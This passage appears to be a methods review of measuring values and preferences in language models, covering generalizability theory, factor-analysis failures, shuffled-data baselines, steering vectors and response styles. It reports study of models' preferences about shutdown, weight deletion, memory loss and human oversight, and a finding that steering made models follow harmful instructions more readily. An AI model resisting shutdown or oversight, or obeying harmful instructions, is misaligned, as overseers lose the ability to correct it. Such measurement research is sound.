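S is the variance between models that persists across instruments. I is the variance from models reacting differently to different instruments, and E is the residual, mostly variation between runs. The design has nᵢ instruments and nᵣ runs on each. G is the share of variance in the scores that fresh instruments and runs would reproduce. In a *decision study*, researchers take S, I and E from a pilot study and calculate the G that a larger study would achieve with other values of nᵢ and nᵣ.

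Whether to treat a facet as fixed or random depends partly on what the study is for. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats prompts and test items as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually pick models on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of them. A value questionnaire for comparing four named products could also treat models as fixed, but a study of whether language models as a class have a benevolence factor would need to treat them as random.

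### Hung's five instruments

The fullest application to anything like values is Hung's (2026) *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. It covers what models appear to prefer for themselves, such as whether to continue running, rather than Schwartz's values, so its numbers may not hold for benevolence. Earlier studies of such preferences reached conflicting results, but they differed in their models, outcomes and prompts all at once. Hung held the models and outcomes fixed and varied the instrument.

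There were 15 outcomes, among them shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, human oversight and repetitive work. Five instruments covered each one:

- a forced choice between two described situations
- a "ramp", in which a model collects points from an option with a rising cost until it stops, with the cost in numbers
- the same ramp with the cost in words
- a direct question about the rate at which one outcome trades against another
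- a request that the model predict its own next choice

Eight models went through every combination five times. That should have produced 3,000 scores, but 158 were missing. Because the analysis needs a complete table, Hung dropped Hermes, Claude and Llama. Hermes, a version of Llama that another company trained further, hit the output length limit in 32.4 per cent of its responses. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of requests and answered zero to every scored trade-off question. The results describe only GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, the five models that answered readily.

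Since the instruments used different scales, Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument. This removes any overall difference in level, much as centring does, and leaves each model's profile, meaning which outcomes it favours over others. The variance in those profiles divided up as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, mostly between runs | 0.3279 | 31.1% |
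| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |

The model × outcome row is the part of a model's profile that stays the same across the instruments Hung used, and the model × instrument × outcome row is the part that changes with the instrument. These two parts account for all the differences between models' profiles, and the part that changes is 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6 per cent, of their sum.

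Noise alone would push that share above zero. To measure this effect, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which one true profile per model underlay its scores on all five instruments. The simulated shares form a *null distribution*, the range of values expected when there is no instrument effect. They averaged 0.278, exceeded 0.365 in 5 per cent of the simulations and never went above 0.442. The share in the real data was 0.876, nearly twice the simulated maximum.

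Putting the table's numbers into the formula, with model × outcome as S and the three-way interaction as I, gives

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

About a third of the variance in the measured profiles would therefore remain with a new set of five instruments. With one instrument and one run, the coefficient is 0.051.

How many instruments would it take to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases? At that level the error must be a quarter of S. With five runs per instrument, the error is (0.1963 + 0.3279/5)/nᵢ, so

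nᵢ = 4 × (0.1963 + 0.0656)/0.0279 = 37.5

Rounded up, that is 38 instruments.

The figure of 38 is uncertain because it depends on dividing by a very small quantity. The interaction accounts for 28 of the 38 instruments. When Hung repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out, the 87.6 per cent ranged from 77.7 to 93.4 per cent. The interaction alone would require about 14 instruments at the lower value and 57 at the higher. The coefficient is also based on five models, too few to estimate it precisely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compared five models on four safety benchmarks under four software set-ups, found a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879.

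The instruments weren't independent of one another either. Forced choice and self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically (r = 0.99), and the two ramps agreed at 0.86, but forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung had to write part of the verbal ramp's wording and can't entirely rule out a reversed scale there, but that wouldn't affect the near-zero correlation with the numerical ramp. Two pairs of the five instruments are therefore near-duplicates, and the agreement within each pair makes the profiles look more stable than they would across five different instruments.

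Some outcomes had coefficients much higher than the average. Analysed alone, human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, and a model's attitude to criticism had 0.769. For four others, including weight deletion and memory, the coefficient was zero, meaning the instruments could not tell the models apart at all, though the models were not necessarily indifferent to these outcomes. One value could be measurable in language models when another isn't, so a good overall coefficient for a values questionnaire would not guarantee that it measures a particular value, such as benevolence, reliably.

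### Why more runs soon stop helping

In Hung's data, increasing the runs per instrument from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while increasing the number of instruments from five to ten would raise it to 0.516. With five instruments, infinitely many runs would eliminate the E term and raise the coefficient only to 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963/5), or about 0.42. With a single instrument, the limit is 0.12.

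The same thing happens whenever a design averages over several facets, because the formula divides run-to-run noise by the numbers of conditions of every kind multiplied together, but divides each other source of variation only by its own number of conditions. Didenko and colleagues give the example of a coefficient that rises from 0.347 to 0.365 when the number of repeats goes from one to 20. Those figures come from a projection in the original version of Żatuchin (2026), *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, which analysed scores for how positive chatbots' answers about 20 brands were. The projected design had eight languages, three models and 15 paraphrases, so 20 repeats meant 7,200 queries instead of 360. The corrected version drops the projection, which had no confidence intervals and extrapolated from only three repeated prompts that asked for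 different things and weren't paraphrases. The algebra is still correct, but the two coefficients shouldn't be used as evidence.

Evan Miller of Anthropic makes the argument for ordinary benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions that might have been in it. The variance of the average score is then

(variance between questions + variance between repeated answers/K) / number of questions

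where K is how often the model answers each question. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong answers and questions of every difficulty, going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance by a third. Six answers cut it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same split. For the PVQ-RR this means that more runs will pin down a model's average on the six benevolence items ever more exactly, without any information about how it would answer a seventh.

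Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this problem, even though the answers then vary less and one run seems enough. Miller shows that it can move the variation into the differences between questions, where repetition can't reduce it. In one example, a true-or-false test, it triples the variance that repetition can't reduce.

Anand found a similar limit in tests that a language model grades. If only one model does the grading, adding questions can't remove its bias towards some systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, reaching a coefficient of 0.75 took 77 questions with one grader and 30 with two. With one grader, no number of questions was enough to reach 0.80. Messing points out that as data accumulate, the usual confidence interval narrows around a figure that still depends on an arbitrary choice of prompt and grader, so it becomes *less* likely to contain the true value.

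Sometimes, though, very few runs are enough. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, counted the brands that models recommended. In the corrected analysis, five runs gave a reliability coefficient of 0.96 for telling 250 different questions apart, but only 0.27 (interval 0 to 0.52) for five versions of one question, because the 250 questions differed more from one another than the five versions did. Reliability depends on what is being compared, so a questionnaire that easily separates a flattering model from a blunt one may fail to separate two polite assistants.

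### Clustered errors and related models

If a study keeps every run in the analysis, the standard errors should allow for the clusters. Miller's recommended formula starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for each pair of answers in the same cluster. The term is positive when both answers lie on the same side of the overall average. If answers within a cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one.

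Miller's clusters are groups of questions, and those tests have hundreds of them. A panel of language models has far fewer clusters. As Didenko and colleagues report, the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller warn that clustered standard errors come out too small when there are few clusters, and put the usual minimum at about 50. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time gives one 8 to 12 per cent of the time. Having few items is also a problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the PVQ-RR has 57 items.

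Counting each model as one observation still overstates the number of independent observations if some of the models are related. Models from one developer may share a base model, training data or the same people's judgements about good answers. Different developers also use much of the same public text, and some train on the output of a competitor's model. Anand replicated the grading study with five open models and found that graders from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, after adjusting for how each used the scale. Nine graders from three families are therefore less varied than nine unrelated graders would be, although Anand also found that mixing families didn't reduce the number of graders needed.

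Family names are an imperfect guide to which models are statistically dependent. In Hung's data, GLM and Kimi, from two different Chinese companies, had the most similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.95. Llama and Hermes have the same base weights, but their profiles correlated at only 0.05. Hermes gave a usable answer to just 37.1 per cent of requests, so its profile may be mostly noise. Models with no common origin will also have correlated profiles if most models favour engaging work over shutdown.

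Kish's formula estimates how much correlation within model families reduces the effective sample. Suppose a panel has 20 models, four from each of five families, and that models within a family correlate at 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which leaves an effective sample of eight models. The clusters are now the five families. There are probably not 50 language model families of truly separate origin.

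## Telling an absent value from too few data

When the benevolence model failed in the four-chatbot study, the researchers suggested that either the chatbots lack a robust concept of compassion or the sample was too small. A factor model can also fail for other reasons, some of which would apply even if all four chatbots were thoroughly benevolent.

If every model gave every benevolence item a 6, the scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no correlations from which to extract a benevolence factor. A missing factor therefore doesn't imply a low score, and neither a missing factor nor a low score implies that the models lack the concept.

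### Five causes and their signatures

The search for a solution can fail to converge, or it can produce an *improper solution*, one with impossible values such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1. The easiest check is to restart the search from different initial values. If the problem persists, there are five main possible causes.

| Cause | What the answers look like | Test that sets it apart |
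|---|---|---|
| No shared factor | Items barely correlate | Correlations stay near zero as the panel of models grows |
| Too few independent observations | Leaving out one model changes the loadings a lot | Loadings settle down as the panel grows |
| Almost no variation | Nearly every answer is 5 or 6 | Variance of each item, before any fitting |
| Near-duplicate items | Two items correlate at almost 1 | Refit without one of the pair |
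| Wrong structure | Caring items correlate more with each other than with dependability items | Compare one factor with two |

Too few data and an absent factor are easy to confuse because both make the loadings unstable. To tell them apart, a researcher can simulate many data sets that do contain a benevolence factor, with the same number of models and runs as the real study, and count how often the software fails. If it rarely fails, sample size is a poor explanation.

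A wrong structure more often produces a bad fit than no fit at all. Splitting one real factor into two tends to push the correlation between them towards 1 or above it.

### What the benevolence answers can show

*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* reports an alpha of 0.935 for the six items. If k items have equal variance, their average correlation is α/(k − (k − 1)α), which here is 0.935/(6 − 4.675), or about 0.71. The answers to the six items were therefore related, but differences between the four chatbots' average ratings could account for all of that correlation.

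The same average correlation could also come from two factors. Six items make 15 pairs. Six of these pairs are within caring or within dependability, and the other nine pair an item from one with an item from the other. If the pairs within each half correlate at 0.95 and the pairs across halves at 0.55, the average is still (6 × 0.95 + 9 × 0.55)/15 = 0.71 and alpha is unchanged, but caring and dependability are separate factors that correlate at only 0.55/0.95 = 0.58.

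A small sample alone does not explain the failure to converge. Small samples mostly prevent convergence when a factor has only two or three items or when the loadings are low. With six items that share one factor and correlate at 0.71, the model should converge easily even with 40 observations, provided the observations are independent.

Four chatbots give four averages per item, and only three of those can vary freely once the overall mean is subtracted. A table of covariances among six items built from these averages alone therefore has at most three independent dimensions, so it lacks the inverse that the usual fitting methods need. The remaining dimensions have to come from variation between runs of the same chatbot. If the chatbots gave nearly the same answers every time, that variation would be tiny, and a pair of near-duplicate items would make the fit even less stable. This would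 explain both the high alpha and the failed fit, which a missing concept of compassion doesn't explain as easily.

In the study's preprint, *The Invisible Embedded “Values” Within Large Language Models*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2023) let the errors of some items correlate wherever a *modification index* suggested it. This index estimates how far chi-square would fall if the model had one more free parameter, and software calculates it from a finished solution. The benevolence model never reached a solution, so the team could not use the index to repair it as they had the others.

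Such repairs matter. The preprint and the published article report identical alphas, so they presumably used the same answers, but their fits differ. Power met every criterion in the preprint, including a stricter limit of 2.5 on the chi-square ratio, but missed one criterion in the article. Benevolence failed in both. It converged in the team's later study, possibly because of the correlated errors or the extra runs.

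The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the answers rose and fell together because of benevolence or because of a general habit of giving high or low ratings. Researchers could still use the existing answers to narrow down why the fit failed, by checking the correlations among the six items and the variation within each chatbot, and by repeating the fit with one chatbot left out at a time.

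### Four hundred runs of one model

Peereboom and colleagues had about forty times as many runs per model. After discarding invalid responses, they kept 399 runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 of GPT-4 and 401 of GPT-4 Turbo, and compared them with 365 people in Britain. Newer models have since replaced these three, but the statistical problems remain. Each person answered two questionnaires, and so did the model in each run. The HEXACO-60 has ten items for each of six personality traits, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on psychopathy, cruelty and two kinds of entitlement.

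GPT-4 Turbo's answers did not vary, which left two language models to analyse, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the HEXACO-60, the six-factor model converged for people, though with a comparative fit index (CFI) of only 0.75. It produced factor correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and never converged for GPT-4.

The researchers then tried exploratory factor analysis, which looks for the factors that best explain the correlations between items. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, such as "I feel that I am an unpopular person", where agreement counts against the trait. The analysis also found no sensible structure in another 401 responses per model at each of ten fixed temperatures. A factor made up of reversed items suggests that the models tended to agree or disagree regardless of what the item said. The PVQ-RR has no reversed items, so the same tendency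 would look like a strong common factor there.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fell short on the KMO index, an estimate of how much variance the items share, for the dark traits. Peereboom and colleagues concluded that there was no underlying factor to find, but their averages suggest another explanation. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.68 on psychopathy, on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 1.66. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is √(0.68 × 4.32), or 1.71, which would require every run to average exactly 1 or exactly 6. So roughly one run in seven must have chosen the top answer for almost every item, while the rest chose the bottom one.

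The other three dark traits have almost the same average and spread, so the items must have jumped together in those runs and were strongly related. KMO can also fall when items are near-duplicates, because some pairs then stay closely related even after controlling for all the other items. The four separate traits were missing, but a few odd runs had probably created one very large common factor.

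GPT-4's problem is different because its cruelty scores barely varied. They averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is what 386 runs at 1 and a single run at 4.5 would give. GPT-4 Turbo chose the lowest answer to every cruelty item in all 401 runs. Factor analysis can't find a factor in answers that never vary, but those answers are still a very clear self-description.

Peereboom and colleagues argue that even if a model is more like one person than a population, the dark traits should correlate negatively with honesty and humility, as they do in people (−0.33 to −0.57). In GPT-3.5, the correlations were about +0.41. This inference is doubtful because a correlation between people need not hold within one person. Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any given typist makes more errors when speeding up. The results are good evidence against treating runs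 as respondents, but much weaker evidence that the traits don't exist in language models, since 400 runs of one model contain no differences between models for a factor to explain.

### Shuffled data as a yardstick

Structure can also appear to be present when it isn't. A common way to compare two sets of factor loadings, x and y, is Tucker's φ:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Researchers often treat a Tucker's φ of 0.85 or more as a sign that two factors are similar. But φ doesn't subtract each factor's mean loading first, so two sets of positive loadings can score high even when their patterns differ. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on three items, compared with 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, give φ = 1.00/1.16 = 0.86, even though the order is reversed.

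*Plausible but Not Valid*, from August 2026, addresses this with a null distribution. It had 37 models answer four workplace questionnaires in the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees. For each model and questionnaire, the analysis extracted three factors, matched them to the factors in the answers of 263 employees, and calculated φ. It then shuffled the item labels on the model's loadings 500 times, repeating the matching and recalculating φ each time. A model beats chance if its original φ exceeds at least 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

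| Questionnaire | Mean φ | Mean φ after shuffling | Models above chance | Models without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 | 7 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 | 0 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 | 2 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 | 2 |

Work engagement has the highest φ, but for ten of the 37 models its φ is within the range expected by chance, including Nemotron 3 Super's φ of 0.856. Work performance has a lower φ but much stronger evidence.

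*Plausible but Not Valid* attributes the high chance level for work engagement to its 17 items and three factors. That can't be the whole reason, since the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors but a lower chance level. A more likely cause is that one general factor dominates people's responses to each of the other three questionnaires. When every item has a similar positive loading, shuffling the labels changes little. In that case, a result within chance means the test could not distinguish the model's factors from shuffled ones, and the model may still have the human structure.

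Seven models failed to reach a solution on the work performance questionnaire, while all 30 that reached one beat chance. Non-convergence was therefore most common where the human structure was easiest to detect, so it is not good evidence that the seven models had no structure.

Most models' answers were too consistent with one another. Alpha, which measures this consistency within a subscale, was higher than in people for 79 per cent of combinations of model and subscale. The study attributes this to the models' narrow use of the scale, with typical standard deviations about half the human ones. But narrower use alone can't raise alpha, because halving every answer's distance from the midpoint leaves it unchanged. The variation specific to single items must have shrunk proportionally more than the variation the items share.

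The same method would suit benevolence, with two different shuffles:

- Shuffling item labels would test whether the benevolence items belong together. The analyst draws six items at random from the 57, calculates alpha, and repeats this many times. If random sets also reach 0.93, the high alpha belongs to the chatbots' general rating habits. This needs no new runs.
- Shuffling models would test whether two scores are related at all. The shuffle has to move each model's runs as a block, because otherwise it treats runs as independent. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/24, or 0.04, even if the real order matches perfectly.

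### Putting an upper bound on an absence

A non-significant correlation doesn't show that the true correlation is zero. If the observed correlation across n models is zero, the 95 per cent interval extends to about tanh(1.96/√(n − 3)) on either side. The data therefore can't rule out correlations of up to 0.96 with four models, 0.40 with 25, or 0.20 with 100.

In *equivalence testing*, the null hypothesis is that a correlation is large enough to matter, rather than that it is zero. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest correlation that would matter, say 0.30, and then tests two hypotheses, that the true value is at least +0.30 and that it is at most −0.30. Rejecting both at the 5 per cent level supports the claim that any correlation is negligible. This is equivalent to finding that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.30 and +0.30.

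Suppose two benevolence items correlate at 0.05, and an equivalence test counts any correlation between −0.30 and 0.30 as negligible. With 25 models, the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.29 to 0.38, so the test is inconclusive. With 100 models, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.21, which is within the bounds, so the test indicates that the correlation is negligible. If the true correlation is zero, a study needs about 93 independent models for an 80 per cent chance of reaching that result, or about 212 if the bounds are ±0.20.

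Noisy answers can make a value look absent by weakening the correlation between its items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, answers to the same item from two identical requests correlated at 0.55. If both items have that reliability, a true correlation of 0.40 between them shrinks to 0.55 × 0.40, or 0.22. Averaging many runs per model reduces the problem. A ceiling has a similar effect, because when all the models answer 5 or 6, there is little except noise left to correlate. A claim of absence would be more convincing with a positive control, meaning another value whose items vary about as much in the same panel and do correlate. It would also have to exclude refusals, since a missing answer isn't evidence of a missing value.

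### Recognising benevolence and holding it

The worry about compassion was about concepts, which can be tested more directly by checking whether models can identify benevolence in a text. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked which value each text expressed most clearly. The prompt listed the names of the values without defining them. Of the 21 models, 20 gave valid answers often enough to be included in the analysis.

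The models chose the reference value 68.3 per cent of the time. They recognised benevolence most reliably, in 81.8 per cent of the texts that expressed it, and universalism least reliably, in 47.5 per cent. They labelled 29.5 per cent of universalism texts as benevolence, typically mistaking fairness to everyone for personal kindness. They made the opposite error in only 2.9 per cent of cases.

High recall partly reflects how freely a model uses a label. Twenty models each judged 100 texts per value, making 2,000 judgements for each value. The models correctly answered benevolence about 1,636 times and gave the same answer about 590 times for universalism texts, so at most 74 per cent of their benevolence answers can have been right. But free use of the label doesn't explain the whole pattern. Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers 10,000 times, keeping the number of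 times it wrongly used each label, and the models' actual confusion of universalism with benevolence was well above what the shuffles produced.

The choice of texts may make the models look better than they are. A text entered the set only if two other language models agreed on its value, which favours texts that are easy for language models to label. Two people, working independently, chose the same value for only 62.4 per cent of the texts. But the results hardly changed when the analysis was limited to the 611 texts on which both people agreed with the reference label.

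These results, which come from later models than the four chatbots of 2023, make it hard to argue that current language models lack a concept of benevolence. The models' concept seems broader than Schwartz's, since it often includes the welfare of strangers. The results don't show that a model *holds* the value, because the question was about the text, not the model's own preferences, and a model could recognise kindness without valuing it.

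### Value directions inside the model

Another approach looks for benevolence in a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent text at each layer as the model processes it. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected answers to 26,334 real user queries and had another model mark which answers expressed a given value. They averaged the activations separately for answers that did and didn't express it, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with that value. This works within a single model, so it doesn't depend on differences between models.

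Adding such a direction to the activations while the model answers, which is called *steering*, changes what the model produces. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering raised English PVQ scores by 1.86 points on the six-point scale, averaged over the ten values. This figure somewhat overstates the effect, because Han and colleagues used PVQ scores to choose where to steer. When the model answered in its own words and another model graded it from 0 to 10, the gain was 1.03 points. Steering towards benevolence also reduced power-seeking and ethical violations in a set of text-based games.

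Han and colleagues also extracted directions from answers given under an instruction to prioritise a value. These directions overlapped only partly with those from answers given without it. The difference between the two was similar for all ten values, and steering models along it made them follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. This is a reason for caution about the four-chatbot study, which asked each chatbot to describe the personality its creators wanted. The answers may have depended partly on a general readiness to follow instructions.

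If the directions capture something like Schwartz's values, values next to each other on his circle should have similar directions. The values do roughly form this circle in the part that Han and colleagues found common to instructed and uninstructed answers, and the pattern is clearer for the four broad groups than for the ten individual values.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared the angles between 20 value directions in Qwen3.5-9B-Base with the angles on the theory's circle of values, and found that the match depended heavily on how the directions were extracted. Methods that average activations, like that of Han and colleagues, gave rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.51. Methods that adjust a direction until it produces the desired output gave 0.03 to 0.12, though they steered the model about as well. A direction can therefore change a model's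 answers about benevolence without having the relations to other values that the theory predicts.

The best correlation, 0.51, has a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but that calculation assumes all 190 pairs of values are independent, when they come from only 20 directions. Shuffling the 20 value labels would be a fairer test. The best correlation fell to 0.33 in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use.

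*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) matches kinds of evidence to kinds of claim. Claims about the mechanism behind a model's behaviour require interventions such as steering. A claim that a model has a stable trait requires evidence of reliability, internal structure and relations with other measures. Steering can't replace this evidence, because models with very different levels of benevolence can all have a benevolence direction. A model needs some representation of kindness to write either a kind character or a recognisably cruel one.

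## Whether models' answers group into the ten human values

Language models could have something like benevolence without having the value that Schwartz described. His theory predicts that items for the same value correlate with each other, that neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle of values rise and fall together, and that opposite values trade off. Whether researchers find this pattern in models depends heavily on what varies in their data. Some have one model play hundreds of characters and look for the pattern across the characters. Others look for it across many models that each answer by default, which is the comparison needed to say that one model is more benevolent than another.

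### One model playing many characters

Rozen and colleagues put all 57 PVQ-RR items into a single conversation, so that a model answered them together, as a person would. They tested six models (GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2) with five prompts and temperatures of 0 and 0.7, running each combination 300 times. For each set of runs, they correlated the 19 values, mapped them with multidimensional scaling, and laid the result over the human map from the 49 cultural groups. The misfit in this table is the sum of the squared distances between the two maps after the best alignment, so 0 is a perfect match.

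| Prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Demographic | An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Name | A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Persona | A short character sketch that the model wrote | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | A phrase that expresses one value | 0.10 to 0.23 |

Only the value anchor gives a close match in all six models. It is an instruction to answer as a person who is, for instance, "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases come from a different questionnaire, so they don't repeat the PVQ items. Each prompt mentions only one value, but the ratings of the others also shift. The anchored value is rated highest, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower, and values on the far side lowest. In five of the six models, the ratings roughly follow a sine wave around the circle.

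A wave like that is enough to produce the human correlations. Suppose a model with an anchor at angle θ rates the value at angle v in proportion to cos(v − θ). If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between values v and w is exactly cos(v − w). With 19 values, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95, while values on opposite sides correlate at almost −1. The good match therefore shows that these models have learnt which values go together in people and can apply this to a character. It is much weaker evidence about the assistant when it has no assigned character.

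An anchor isn't always necessary for a good fit, though. In the two Gemma models, a name or a demographic description that mentioned no value produced misfits between 0.12 and 0.23, about as good as an anchor did.

With the basic prompt, Rozen and colleagues found either very little variation between runs or inconsistent answers to items for the same value. They concluded that a model isn't like an individual with coherent priorities. That may be too strong, because at temperature 0 almost nothing varies under the basic prompt except whether the items describe a man or a woman. Answers vary more at 0.7, but only by chance within one assistant, whereas Schwartz's circle describes differences between people.

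### Scoring values from free text

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for the circle of values across 17 models in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. In their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), GPT-4o writes five open-ended questions for each value, such as whether to follow one's own vision for a team project or go along with the team's plan. The model under test answers in its own words rather than rating itself, and another language model breaks the answer into short statements of what matters in it.

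A third model, ValueLlama, then estimates how likely each statement is to support or oppose a value. The statement's score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. The tested model's score on the value is the average over all relevant statements and ranges from −1 to 1. Ye, Xie and colleagues tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items for 50 values that they had kept out of its training data. It correctly judged whether an item supported or opposed its value 91.5 per cent of the time.

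When the 17 models answered ordinary questionnaires, almost all the correlations between Schwartz's values were positive, as if some models gave higher ratings to everything. The same happened with ValueBench, a method that turns questionnaire items into requests for advice and has another model rate how far each answer leans towards yes. With GPV, neighbouring values mostly correlated positively and distant ones negatively, which is closer to what Schwartz's theory predicts.

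Ye, Xie and colleagues also publish every model's GPV scores, which makes it possible to calculate the correlations for particular pairs.

| Pair of values | Position on the circle | Correlation across 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity and tradition | Neighbours | 0.80 |
| Conformity and security | Neighbours | 0.65 |
| Conformity and self-direction | Opposed | −0.63 |
| Universalism and power | Opposed | −0.64 |
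| Benevolence and universalism | Neighbours | −0.21 |
| Benevolence and power | Opposed | 0.19 |

Conformity mostly fits the theory's predictions, but benevolence doesn't. Its correlations with universalism and power both have the opposite sign from the one predicted, though neither is statistically significant, since a correlation across 17 models has to exceed about 0.48 to reach p < 0.05. This is probably a ceiling effect, because nearly everything relevant that the models wrote supported benevolence. Their benevolence scores therefore varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, compared with 0.13 for conformity.

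The results for conformity also need some caution. Six of the 17 models are different sizes of Qwen1.5, so there are fewer than 17 independent observations. Removing one unusual model, Vicuna, shrinks the correlation between conformity and self-direction from −0.63 to −0.32.

Another check compared scores on similar values from different theories. The average correlation across four such pairs was 0.57 for GPV, 0.21 for questionnaires and −0.01 for ValueBench. But ValueBench did best on benevolence, the value that caused problems in the four-chatbot study. Its scores for benevolence and the counterpart value, concern for others, correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.38 for GPV and 0.22 for questionnaires.

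GPV's better structure may come partly from ValueLlama itself. Ye, Xie and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama learnt how values correlate during training and uses this when it scores text, which they count as a strength. But if it tends to score text high on tradition whenever it scores it high on conformity, the two scores will correlate across models whatever the models' values are. Scoring conformity from half of each model's answers and tradition from the other half would reduce the problem, because a single statement could no longer raise both scores, though ValueLlama's general associations between values would remain.

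### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* provides the best evidence that models differ in ways Schwartz's theory doesn't describe. In the study, 50 models answered 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and well-being, one item per request. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 47.1 per cent of it, and the second for 12.0 per cent. Of the 45 scores, 32 had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 or below -0.5.

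To find out what this component is, the researchers had three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rate 300 items on six properties. These included how far an item concerns inner life, such as feelings or sensations, and social desirability, meaning how favourably agreement would portray the respondent. The researchers used the ratings of 289 items to predict how strongly each item correlated with the component. The standardised coefficient was 0.233 for inner life and −0.406 for social desirability. The intervals for the other four properties all included zero.

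Models at one end of the component tend to agree with statements about having inner experiences, while those at the other end choose answers that would make a person look good. The six ratings together account for only 22.1 per cent of the variation between items.

When the prompt changed from a neutral one to one asking the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between them fell by about 61 per cent. The fall was especially large for some items close to Schwartz's values. The variance was about 16 times as large under the neutral prompt as under the human one for "I seek out pleasure in life", and about 13 times as large for an item about being compassionate and soft-hearted. The models largely agreed about what a typical person would say, but not about how to answer when the prompt didn't specify a respondent. A low rating on a caring item could therefore mean that a model gives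 caring little weight, or that it avoids describing itself as something that cares.

The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score before the main analysis, which discarded any further dimensions within it, so the 47.1 per cent is not the share of all differences in the models' answers. In a separate analysis of 30 items on Schwartz's values, using the 35 models that answered all of them, they retained three factors.

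Three factors are compatible with the circle of values, because positions on a circle need only two dimensions and a general tendency to give high ratings would add a third. Responses from 35 models to 30 items also couldn't give reliable estimates of ten separate factors. Testing the theory would require checking whether items for neighbouring values have similar loadings, which can't be inferred from the number of factors.

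### Response styles, and what centring leaves behind

A *response style* is a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the item's content, for example by agreeing with everything. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites work by Tom Sühr and colleagues in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

Reversed items can expose this habit. Suppose the answer to an ordinary item is t + a + e, where t is the trait, a is the tendency to agree and e is error. The answer to a reversed item is then −t + a + e. If the three parts are independent of each other, the covariance between the two items is

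var(a) − var(t)

The covariance between a regular item and a reversed item for the same value is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait (t) and positive when they differ mainly in how readily they agree (a). The reversed-item factors in the GPT models fit the second case. The PVQ-RR has no reversed items, so two items for the same value have a covariance of var(t) + var(a), which is positive in both cases.

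Lin also describes *factorial collapse*, in which training makes models agreeable or inclined to give socially desirable answers. This narrows the range of their answers and raises the correlations between items, which produces a high alpha and one general factor instead of several traits.

Centring removes a uniform tendency to agree, but not social desirability, which affects some items more than others. Suppose two models have the same values, with centred scores of +0.6 for benevolence and −1.4 for power. One of them also tends to give socially desirable answers, which adds 0.4 to its benevolence score, subtracts 0.4 from its power score and leaves its overall average unchanged. Its centred scores become +1.0 and −1.8, as if it valued benevolence more and power less.

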